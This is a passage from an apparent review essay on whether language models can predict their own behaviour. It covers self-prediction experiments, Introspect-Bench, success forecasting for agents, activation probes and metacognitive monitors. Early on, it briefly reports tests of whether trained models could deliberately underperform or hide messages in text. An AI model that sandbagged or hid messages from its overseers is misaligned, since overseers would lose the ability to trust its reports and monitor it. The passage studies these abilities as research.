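The models' failures on longer answers also fit the hypothesis. They did no better than the baseline at predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review, or the length of a reply. A single pass can produce the next word but probably not a whole story. In principle, a model could still predict the name by knowing that it tends to call its detectives Sarah, but these models either had not learned such facts about themselves or could not use them.

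A similar failure occurred when the answer depended on a longer exchange. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. To simulate itself here, Llama would have had to do a lot in one pass, working out its first answer, the user's doubt and its own reaction. Both models probably learned which kinds of question Llama tends to change its answer on, which another model can learn as well as Llama can.

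The skill also mostly didn't spread to related tasks. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, the trained GPT-4o did no better than a version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction, except on a task where models predict their own tokens. Its score there rose from 0.26 to 0.41. Binder and colleagues also found no clear improvement in its ability to coordinate with copies of itself, deliberately underperform, or hide messages in text.

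All of this evidence comes from models' outputs, and Binder and colleagues present self-simulation as speculation. A small experiment by Naphade and colleagues is consistent with the idea. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words, then asked it what its first or second word would be. The training included no prediction questions like these, but the model gave the assigned words more accurately than before. The researchers made the task easier by limiting its output to the 50 possible words. Still, the result suggests that when a model learns to answer a prompt in a certain way, it also partly learns to predict that answer.

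### Does the model just ignore the hypothetical?

Critics of the paper offered a simpler explanation, that training might only have taught the models to skip the words "if you were asked". The question "If you were asked to name the next country in this list, what would be the third letter of your answer?" would then become "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?" The model would work out the next country and report its third letter, without representing anything about itself. It would still match its own earlier answer more often than another model would, because the same network would be answering nearly the same question twice.

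Binder and his co-authors replied that if the hypothetical were only a rephrasing, untrained models should already do well. Before training, only Llama 70B and GPT-4o matched their own behaviour better than other models', and only GPT-4o beat the baseline, by a small margin. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) also reports that models do poorly when asked how they would respond to a slightly different message. In one example, a user called Annie asks how the model would respond if she introduced herself as Eliza. A model may misunderstand and ask Annie whether she wants to change her name, or it may predict a greeting that differs from the one it actually gives.

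This reply shows that models don't skip the framing by default, but training could have taught them to. Binder's second argument is better. He accepts that the models may be doing something this narrow, but argues that it can still tell a model something about itself. A person can learn about their values by imagining a moral dilemma and noticing what they would do. Similarly, if a model works out that it would recommend raising prices and reports that this is the wealth-seeking choice, it has reported something true about its own tendencies.

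The dispute hardly matters for a simulation module, because a forecast made by answering the question internally is as useful as any other equally accurate forecast. It matters much more for claims about introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Every answer a model gives depends on its internal states, but nobody would say that a model is introspecting when it judges whether a review is positive. In their view, introspection also requires the model to represent its own states as such, which self-simulation does not require.

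*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that these experiments don't show that models are aware of how they process information.

### Controlling for similarity between models

Cross-prediction has another problem. Different companies trained Llama and GPT-4o on different data. If Llama predicts its own answers better than GPT-4o does, the reason might be that GPT-4o is too different from Llama, and another model very similar to Llama would also predict them well.

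*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models have privileged access to themselves. A model with such access should predict itself better than it predicts a nearly identical model. The paper tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, such as versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in random initialization.

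Their first experiment used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked each model which sentence is better, 1 or 2, and compared the probabilities it gave to those two answers. They asked in both orders and averaged the results, in case the model favoured whichever sentence came first. Then, for every pair of models A and B, they calculated how closely A's stated preferences tracked B's direct preferences across 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative.

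The models did well on the grammar task by both measures, so they understood the questions. But their stated preferences correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. More similar models predicted each other better, and a model predicted its twin about as well as it predicted itself. After accounting for similarity, Song and colleagues found that models predicted themselves slightly less well than expected.

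In the second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. The texts were 1,000 examples each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings have no correct answer, so the models had more room to differ and any self-knowledge would be easier to detect. Self-prediction showed no advantage in this experiment either.

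These results don't refute Binder and colleagues, because the models weren't trained to predict themselves and the questions were about language. A model asked which of two sentences is better English should give the right answer about English, even if its own probabilities favour the other sentence. Larger models' direct answers about grammar were more accurate than their probabilities. Song and colleagues also accept that larger, closed models might show introspection.

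Similarity between models is still a serious challenge to the cross-prediction results. A better test would train a near-twin of Llama on Llama's behaviour and compare how well each predicts it. If the twin did as well as Llama, the self-advantage would reflect similarity, and a developer could use a similar model as the forecaster. If Llama still predicted itself better, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

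### Beating an outsider at the same cost

An outsider could be another model trained on examples, or it could run the model and look at what it does. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) takes this into account in its definition of introspection. A process counts only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to an outsider without special knowledge.

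They were responding to a looser definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who counted a self-report as introspection if it was accurate and the internal state had caused it. Suppose an experimenter takes a feverish person's temperature while they sleep and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report the fever, and the fever caused that report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

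Song, Lederman and colleagues tested four GPT and Gemini models on a similar task. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. On only the clearly high and clearly low settings, the models did no better than chance, and they were no more accurate about their own temperature than about that of other models.

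Self-knowledge about temperature is hard to find, because the network normally receives no information about this setting and can only guess it from the text, as an outsider would.

Comparing compute is more revealing for the hypothetical-question test. A model needs about one forward pass to forecast the second character of its answer. An outsider who can run the model also needs about one pass, since the first token usually contains the second character, and the result will almost always be right. A forecast with 49% accuracy is much worse. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

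Forecasting can save much more computation when the answer is long. Generating a 700-token story takes 700 passes through the model, while forecasting the main character's name takes only a few. Even a moderately accurate forecast could be worth having here, but the evidence for self-prediction is weakest on this kind of question, where the trained models failed to beat the baseline. An answer that follows a long chain of thought is a middle case, because the reasoning takes many passes but the conclusion can be a single word.

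### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues included this case in Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 test items from March 2026. They did no self-prediction training and forbade chain of thought in the forecasts. The benchmark has four tasks:

- **K-th word.** The model predicts a particular word of its answer to an open-ended request. The published settings cover the first three words.
- **Ethical dilemmas.** The model predicts how likely it is to choose each of two actions after reasoning at length.
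- **Prompt recognition.** The model sees a text it wrote and picks the prompt that produced it from several paraphrases.
- **Heads-up.** The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Scores on the k-th word task ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o scored 55.8%. These figures are not comparable with Binder and colleagues' results, because the properties differ and the first few words of an answer are often easy to guess.

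Naphade and colleagues tested for privileged access by comparing how well each model predicted itself with how well other models predicted it. On average, the models predicted themselves better (p = 0.021). This is decent evidence that some advantage exists, but the p-value doesn't measure how large the advantage is.

The paper's table of scores suggests that the advantage is small. It lists ten models and a "Self Introspection" row, which presumably gives the average score of models predicting themselves, while the other rows show how well each model predicts in general. The self-introspection row ranks sixth of eleven by average score, at 64.19%, which is 0.8 points above the mean of the ten models and 2.75 points below the best one, Grok 4.1 Fast.

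| Task | Self-introspection row | Mean of the ten models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-th word | 54.6% | 52.3% | 60.4% |
| Ethical dilemmas | 68.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| Prompt recognition | 39.1% | 43.4% | 60.7% |
| Heads-up | 94.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |

On this reading, models had a modest advantage in predicting their own choices in dilemmas and a slight one in predicting their own words. They had no advantage in the two tasks that work backwards from an output. Prompt recognition looks especially weak because the published prompt offers three options, so random guessing would score 33%. Nearly every model scored above 90% on heads-up, so any difference would be hard to detect.

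Even the advantage on dilemmas may come partly from how the researchers chose them. They generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. This made the test harder to pass by common sense, but it also selected cases where an outsider's own opinion is a poor guide to what the target will choose. Each model's first reaction is a better guide to its own later choice, whether or not it has any further self-knowledge. The comparison also doesn't control for similarity between models.

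### Predicting one's own conclusion after reasoning

Naphade and colleagues looked more closely at the dilemmas using GPT-5.2, which was not among the models in the cross-model comparison. They collected three sets of probabilities for the two actions: p, the model's choice after reasoning step by step; p′, its forecast of that choice without reasoning; and p*, its immediate answer to the dilemma. They then used a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the KL divergence:

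KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(action) × log₂ [ p(action) / q(action) ]

Suppose the model chooses action A with probability 0.9 after reasoning, but with probability 0.5 when it answers immediately. It forecasts that it will choose A with probability 0.8 after reasoning. The divergence from its choices after reasoning is about 0.05 bits for the forecast and 0.53 bits for the immediate answer, so the forecast is much closer.

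GPT-5.2 showed this pattern. Its forecasts were much closer to its later conclusions than its immediate answers were. It therefore did more than the simplest form of self-simulation, which would only repeat its first reaction. If the result holds up, a model can partly predict the outcome of reasoning it hasn't done yet, using a small fraction of the computation.

Another possible explanation is that asking a model what it would conclude after careful thought simply makes it think about the dilemma more carefully, or makes its probabilities less extreme. The paper's own analysis of Qwen3-32B suggests this. The forecasting prompt spread the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, more evenly across the text. Copying this attention pattern into the run that produced the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers,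 at the layer where they diverged. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that the more even attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may be giving a better answer to the dilemma without learning anything about itself.

A good control would ask GPT-5.2 to predict what a different capable model would conclude after reasoning. If those forecasts were as close to GPT-5.2's own conclusions as its self-predictions are, the improvement would come from thinking about where careful reasoning generally leads.

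### Forecasting one answer at a time

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed, but the results form a rough pattern. Models have their clearest advantage when they can produce the answer in one pass and have practised reporting on it. The advantage shrinks or disappears without practice, or when the answer depends on a longer exchange or a change in circumstances. For instance, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models trained to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their answers did no better than outsiders with the same training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is an exception, since it found that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour better than other models' explanations do.

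I think the most likely explanation is that models have a limited kind of privileged access, because they can reuse the computation that would produce the answer and an outsider without their weights can't. This doesn't require a stored representation of themselves, and these experiments show little sign of one. The main reason for doubt is the similarity problem, since a very similar model might predict the answer just as well.

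So an agent can usually forecast a short action best by drafting it. If the agent that clears old files from a server starts each action with the name of a command, generating that name takes about as much computation as predicting it and leads to fewer mistakes.

A one-word forecast is worthwhile when the agent would reason for thousands of tokens before choosing a command. Only the GPT-5.2 result here bears directly on this case, and it comes from two-option ethical dilemmas. A developer could test such forecasts on a real agent by logging one before each stretch of reasoning and checking how often it matches the command that follows. For comparison, the log should also include a sister model's forecasts and the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common command.

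## Predicting success or failure before an attempt

The most practical forecast an agent can make about itself is whether its next attempt will succeed. The forecast is one number, while the attempt may take thousands of tokens or hundreds of tool calls, so even a rough forecast can save a lot of computation. An agent that expects to fail can think longer, look something up, hand the job to a stronger model or ask a person.

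Using a forecast of success takes both parts of metacognition, monitoring to produce the forecast and control to change what the agent does as a result. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for deleting the wrong file and 1 point for asking the user first, which prevents the mistake. It should then ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If its forecasts of success never fall below 95%, it will never ask, even if its lowest forecasts are for exactly the deletions that go wrong.

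### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Forecaster A gives every question a 60% chance of being answered correctly. A is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose which answers to check. Forecaster B gives 95% to each of the six questions the model gets right and 85% to each of the four it gets wrong. B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its forecasts imply about nine right answers instead of six.

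Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores 1. They often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups similar forecasts, takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. A's error is 0, and B's is 0.6 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.85 − 0| = 0.37.

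B's fault is much easier to repair than A's. Anyone with a record of B's past results could learn to read 85% as "will fail", but A's ten forecasts are identical, so relabelling them cannot distinguish successes from failures.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated when choosing among explicit options in a suitably formatted question, and better calibrated after seeing a few examples. They then trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. An agent's success is harder to forecast, because it depends on many steps and on results the agent has not yet seen.

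### Before a long task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. They switched off the models' reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable models did not generally predict their success better, except among the Claude models, where the stronger ones were less overconfident and better at ranking.

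*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) takes its longer tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that typically span several files. For 100 tasks, a fresh copy of the model read the task and the code, without running anything, and estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. After the agent finished, another copy reviewed its patch and gave a new estimate.

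| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after reading the patch | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after reading the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the attempt than after reading the result, although they had less information. With only 100 tasks, each of these differences could be luck. GPT's score of 0.62, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75. Still, Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a tidy-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The copy that forecast beforehand gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The copy that read the patch found its logic sound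 and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. However, the instruction lowered GPT's forecasts for good and bad patches by about the same amount (11 and 12 points), so it did not help GPT tell them apart. Rescaling GPT's original forecasts cut the error to 0.01, but a low error doesn't show that a forecaster can tell good patches from bad. Always forecasting 35% would give an error of zero. Claude's and Gemini's forecasts fell further on the patches that failed, which is more useful, but this difference was again small enough to be due to chance.

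### During the attempt

Barkan and colleagues tested whether forecasts improve during the work by asking ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on 499 software tasks from an easier benchmark. Only four models ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than after their first step. The Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on the tasks they failed, so their AUROC improved at first and then fell below its starting value.

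The models in Kaddour and colleagues' study became less confident as the work went on, but this drop did not help predict which tasks would fail. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on the tasks the agent solved than on those it failed. Similarly, *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that uncertainty measures cannot predict failure early in long research tasks. This is probably partly because the agents often abandon a line of search, so doubts about an early lead reveal little about the final answer.

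Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, made an agent write a confidence score c next to each action and scored it against the final outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is 0.3, an agent receives an average reward of 0.79 for forecasting 0.3 and 0.43 for forecasting 0.9, so it does best by giving the true chance. But an agent certain to fail can get the full reward by forecasting 0. Hathidara therefore also rewarded success, and the agent's success rate did not fall.

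With this training, the calibration error of a Qwen2.5-7B agent playing the household game ALFWorld fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Its AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward. A control rewarded for writing its confidence in the right format, whatever the number, gained 0.02. Hathidara trained each version only once, so the differences between versions are unreliable.

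The step number is a serious confound here, because failed attempts at these games tend to run longer and a late step therefore suggests failure. In a related test on recorded games, training raised the AUROC to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in another text game and 0.85 in a simulated shop. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara controlled for those two numbers, the trained agent still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained one scored near 0.5. Training therefore did improve the agent's predictions, but by much less than the raw scores suggest in two of the three games.

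### Reading the model's hidden states

One can train a small network to estimate whether a model's answer is correct from the model's internal activity, instead of asking the model how confident it is. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built such a network, called Gnosis, which has about 5 million parameters and leaves the model itself unchanged. It takes the attention patterns from every layer of the model and the hidden states of the last layer, which are the numbers computed for each token just before the output. Gnosis shrinks both to a fixed size and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

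To train Gnosis, they had the model answer about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions and checked the answers automatically. For the largest model they tested, gpt-oss-20B, generating the answers and training on them took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost $25. Once trained, Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds to judge an answer of any length. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is trained to score other models' answers, took nearly 2.5 seconds when answers could be up to 24,000 tokens long.

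Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with such reward models and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each answer and judged whether it was correct. These are the AUROC scores for two of the models whose answers they judged.

| Questions | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: Gnosis | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: Gemini | gpt-oss-20B: Gnosis | gpt-oss-20B: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
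| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Academic knowledge | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gnosis beat Gemini on every kind of question for the small model, but Gemini won two of the three comparisons for the larger one. Gemini also judged the trivia answers of an even smaller Qwen model slightly better, 0.90 against 0.87. The abstract's claim that Gnosis consistently beats large external judges is therefore too strong. The comparison also favours Gnosis, which had trained on thousands of the same model's right and wrong answers, while Gemini had no information about that model's typical mistakes. The tests left out questions on which the model never reached a valid final answer, an important kind of failure for agents.

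Gnosis evaluates an answer as the model writes it, so it can help decide whether to continue an attempt but not whether to start one. It was almost as accurate after reading 40% of an answer as after reading all of it. If a 10,000-token solution will probably fail, stopping it at 4,000 tokens saves the other 6,000. A simpler probe that reads only the final token's hidden state scored 0.86 on the smallest Qwen model's maths answers, compared with 0.95 for Gnosis.

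### Acting on confidence

A good forecast is useful only if the agent acts on it. Ackerman tested whether models do this, without asking them how confident they were. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees a record of 50 earlier questions, including how often a teammate answered correctly. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should pass those on.

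Many of the models, released in 2024 and 2025, did this, but the effect was weak. After controls, the correlation between answering a question in the game and having answered it correctly in an earlier test was never above 0.3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its better player would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the four question sets. In most cases, the team would have scored higher if the better player had answered everything.

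Some of this was a failure of control. Several models tended not to pass questions to the teammate, even when it had always been right, and OpenAI's models almost always had a bias towards answering. Ackerman suspects that the training that shapes a chat model's manner also affects this choice.

In the Second Chance Game, a model has to know which answer it would give. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. To measure ordinary variation, he also ran a version in which the earlier answer had been lost. After allowing for that variation, the best models changed their answers about half as often as a perfect self-predictor would. A model could also change its answers without self-prediction, by guessing, picking an implausible option or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed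 their answers more often than these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions. These three models showed a form of self-prediction without special training, an ability that the models in Binder and colleagues' experiments mostly lacked.

Barkan and colleagues found fewer problems with control, meaning how models act on their forecasts. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could solve half of them, which meant a perfect forecaster would average $0.50 per contract and a model that accepted everything would break even. The models' decisions were consistent with their stated forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. After several failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 was also shown its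 failures, but it hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing.

Claude's ranking of the contracts was already useful and did not improve, but Claude began to decline the lowest-ranked ones. A similar change could repair forecaster B in the ten-question example. The two studies are compatible because Barkan and colleagues compared decisions with the models' stated forecasts, while Ackerman compared them with whether the models had known the answers.

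### A monitor that chooses between solvers

A system can also leave control to a separate monitor, as in the SOFAI ("slow and fast AI") design that Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues proposed in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021). Fast solvers respond based on past experience, and slow solvers reason and search when the monitor calls on them. The monitor uses a model of the world and a model of "self", which records the system's past actions and how well each solver handles different tasks.

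In a later version by Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, the fast solver is a language model without chain of thought and the slow solver is a reasoning model. It works as follows:

1. The fast solver proposes a solution.
2. The monitor checks it. If it is correct, the system returns it.
3. If it is wrong, the monitor lists the errors and the fast solver tries again, up to 15 times in the longest runs.
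4. If the attempts run out or stop improving, the monitor calls the slow solver.

One test was graph colouring, in which the solver colours each point in a network so that no two connected points match. On networks of 25 points, the system solved 42% of the problems and the reasoning model alone solved 2%. In code debugging, the system fixed 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40%. Most of the gain came within the first five attempts. Khandelwal and colleagues report that the system took less time than the reasoning model, although one passage in their paper describes the reasoning model as faster.

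These results overstate the value of the monitor's choice between solvers, because the reasoning model got one attempt and the fast model got up to 15, with feedback on its errors after each one. A fairer test would give the reasoning model the same feedback. All the models were also small, with about 8 billion parameters.

The monitor also had perfect information, because it counted wrongly coloured connections or ran the program on hidden tests instead of forecasting. A system should check its answer when it can do so easily. Forecasts matter for tasks that are harder to check, such as writing a report or sending an email, where a mistake may become apparent only after it has done harm.

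The best way to hand a problem to the reasoning model depended on the task. The model coloured networks best when it saw only the original problem, but it debugged better when it also saw the fast model's failed attempts. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a failed repair is a useful starting point when only one part of the program is wrong, whereas a bad colouring may need to be redone from scratch.

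### Hard questions and hard questions for this model

The main objection to this work is that a model's confidence may reflect only how hard a question looks. Long questions about obscure subjects are harder for nearly everyone, so a model could predict its failures fairly well without knowing anything about itself. Such a prediction would not count as introspection even on the loose definition that Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, because the model's own knowledge would not have caused it.

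Ackerman's correlations already allow for much of this. He controlled for each question's length and subject, among other features. For models that report token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. A weak link remained between the questions the models could answer correctly and those they chose to answer. The effect was smaller but still present in a stricter version of the game, in which the model first outputs only its decision to answer or delegate.

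The same analysis also supports the objection, because signs of difficulty often predicted the models' choices at least as well as their own uncertainty did. Several models misread these signs, passing more often on questions with numerical answers even though they did better than average on them.

Hathidara's study has the cleanest test because it compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. Both attempts start from the same text, so how hard the task looks can't explain any difference between them. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. So it had mostly learned which tasks were hard for it.

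This may still be a kind of self-knowledge, because a task can be hard for one agent and easy for another. A cross-prediction test, with a second model trained on the agent's record of successes and failures, could show whether it is, but none of these studies ran one on long tasks. The closest evidence is from Gnosis, where a version trained on the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.93 on the maths answers of a 4-billion-parameter one. A version trained on the larger model's own answers scored 0.96, so the signs of error that Gnosis detects are largely shared across the family of models.

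What an agent should do when it predicts failure depends on the cause. If the task is too hard for it, trying again will probably waste computation, and it should ask for help or pass the task on. If only the current attempt has gone wrong, starting again takes fewer resources than either. After training, current agents can predict moderately well whether a task is too hard for them, so a low predicted chance of success is a better reason to hand over a task than to retry it.

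## Predicting and noticing internal states

A simulation module might also get its forecast from inside the network. Before a language model writes its first word, its layers compute thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token of the prompt. These activations may already show what the model is about to do. If so, an outside program could read the forecast from them, or the model could learn to report on them itself.

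### Reading a decision before the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to forecast how a model's answer would end. Despite the paper's title, the probes make the forecasts, and the model never receives them.

Ashok and May had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by writing a short explanation and then its choice. For example, when asked whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or break it down, the model wrote two sentences about the cells and then chose the right option. Ashok and May recorded the activations of layer 18 of 32 at the last token of the prompt, and trained a linear classifier on them to predict the model's eventual choice. A linear classifier only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can't do much reasoning.

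The probe's accuracy varied a lot between sets of questions, so the researchers used its forecasts only when its confidence was high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers test a probe on 1,000 new questions. It assigns a probability of at least 0.6 to 700 of its forecasts, and 590 of those (84%) match the model's later choice. It assigns at least 0.8 to 400 forecasts, and 368 of those (92%) match. If the researchers want 90% of forecasts to match, they set the threshold near 0.8. The probe then answers about 40% of questions, and the model answers the rest.

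On 27 datasets for text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or checking a claim, using a probe's prediction in place of the model's answer cut the number of forward passes by 65% on average. Accuracy rose by about half a point on average and fell by 1.3 points in the worst case. When the probe's prediction differs from the model's answer, the model is more likely to be wrong, so using the prediction does little harm and sometimes helps. Probes trained on other datasets for the same kind of task saved 81% of computation, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average.

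The method also gave early warnings of other behaviour. In one test, the model had to refuse malicious requests, and the probe made confident forecasts for 83% of the prompts, more than 90% of which were right. It was less useful for forecasting whether the model would break a required output format. For one format, the probe made forecasts for just over 8% of the prompts in some datasets and none in another, and its accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the 90% that the threshold was set to achieve.

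Probes almost completely failed to predict whether the model would choose a wrong answer. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't predict a mistake that the model lacks the knowledge to spot. Gnosis detects wrong answers well, but it reads the activations while the model writes its answer. The probes also did somewhat worse on questions that led to longer answers, so they may do worse with agents that reason at length before each action.

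A successful probe doesn't show that the network has already decided. A film review full of praise will lead the model to answer "positive", and the activations at the end of the review will reflect the praise. A separate classifier that read only the review might predict the model's answer just as well. Ashok and May compare their method with the model's full chain of thought, but that comparison can't rule this out.

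*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a probe with enough capacity can memorise quirks of its training data and learn a mapping that the language model never uses. The paper's own probes, small neural networks, gave inconclusive results on whether models plan far ahead.

A developer who only wants an accurate forecast can ignore much of this dispute. For the agent that clears old files from a server, the developer could record the activations at the end of each input and the command that followed, then train a probe on the pairs. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough for Ashok and May. The developer should still compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, which would be simpler and would keep working after an update to the model's internals.

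Some newer probes can read a reasoning model's final answer from its activations well before the answer appears in the text, but they forecast only the run in progress. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) separates this from forecasting how a model would behave if it ran again. Measuring that behavior directly takes dozens or hundreds of fresh runs per prompt, each thousands of forward passes long. The paper's method does these runs once, to label training data, and then trains a forecaster to estimate the result from a single run.

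### Predicting one's own activations as an extra task

A network can also predict its activations itself. Developers add a second task to its ordinary training, so that it outputs an estimate of some of its own activations along with its answer. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, studied how this changes small networks that classify images or film reviews. The loss has two parts:

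loss = w_c × L_c + (w_s / n) × Σᵢ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

L_c is the usual classification loss. The aᵢ are n activations inside the network, and the âᵢ are the network's predictions of them. The numbers w_c and w_s set how much each task counts.

Suppose the network has two activations, 4 and 2, and predicts them as 3 and 2. The second part of the loss is then w_s × (1 + 0) / 2, or half of w_s. Training can reduce it by moving the prediction from 3 towards 4, or by moving the activation from 4 towards 3, which makes the network itself easier to predict.

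The networks did become simpler. When trained on handwritten digits, networks with the extra task had final-layer weights closer to zero than those without it, and a lower local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that roughly counts the parameters a network effectively uses. Making the extra task count more usually strengthened both effects. Accuracy hardly changed, except that the smallest networks failed to learn the digits properly when the extra task counted 20 or 50 times as much as in the mildest version. Premakumar and colleagues report similar simplification for photographs of objects and for film reviews. A journal version appeared in 2026 in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*.

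The results are weaker evidence about self-prediction than the paper's title implies. The digit networks had one hidden layer, and the output layer had to predict that layer's activations while also receiving them as input, so it could nearly succeed by copying them. This is closer to reporting a current state than to forecasting a later one. The comparison networks had no extra task, so any pressure to keep activations small and regular might have caused the simplification. A good control would have each network predict the activations of a different, frozen network, which it can't simplify.

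### Attention schemas and other agents

Premakumar and colleagues were following up attention schema theory, an idea from neuroscience that co-author Michael Graziano developed. It holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. People seem to use overlapping brain systems to model their own attention and other people's, so learning to do one may help with the other.

Several groups have built and tested artificial agents that predict their own attention. According to Premakumar and colleagues' summary, such an agent controls its attention better but improves only modestly on tasks it does alone. The improvement is much larger when several agents have to cooperate, for reasons that are still unknown.

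They suggest that self-modelling makes an agent more regular, and so easier for its partners to predict. When lions hunt together, one starts the chase, several steer the prey and one waits in ambush, so each has to anticipate the others. But a digit classifier has no partners, so their experiments don't test this. It is also unclear whether a network with fewer effective parameters is easier for another network to predict.

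Researchers could test the suggestion against the original theory by pairing an agent that models its own attention with an ordinary agent and measuring how well each predicts the other. If self-modelling helps an agent understand others, its predictions of the ordinary agent should improve. If it only makes the agent's behaviour more regular, the ordinary agent's predictions of it should improve instead.

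### Teaching a language model to report its own workings

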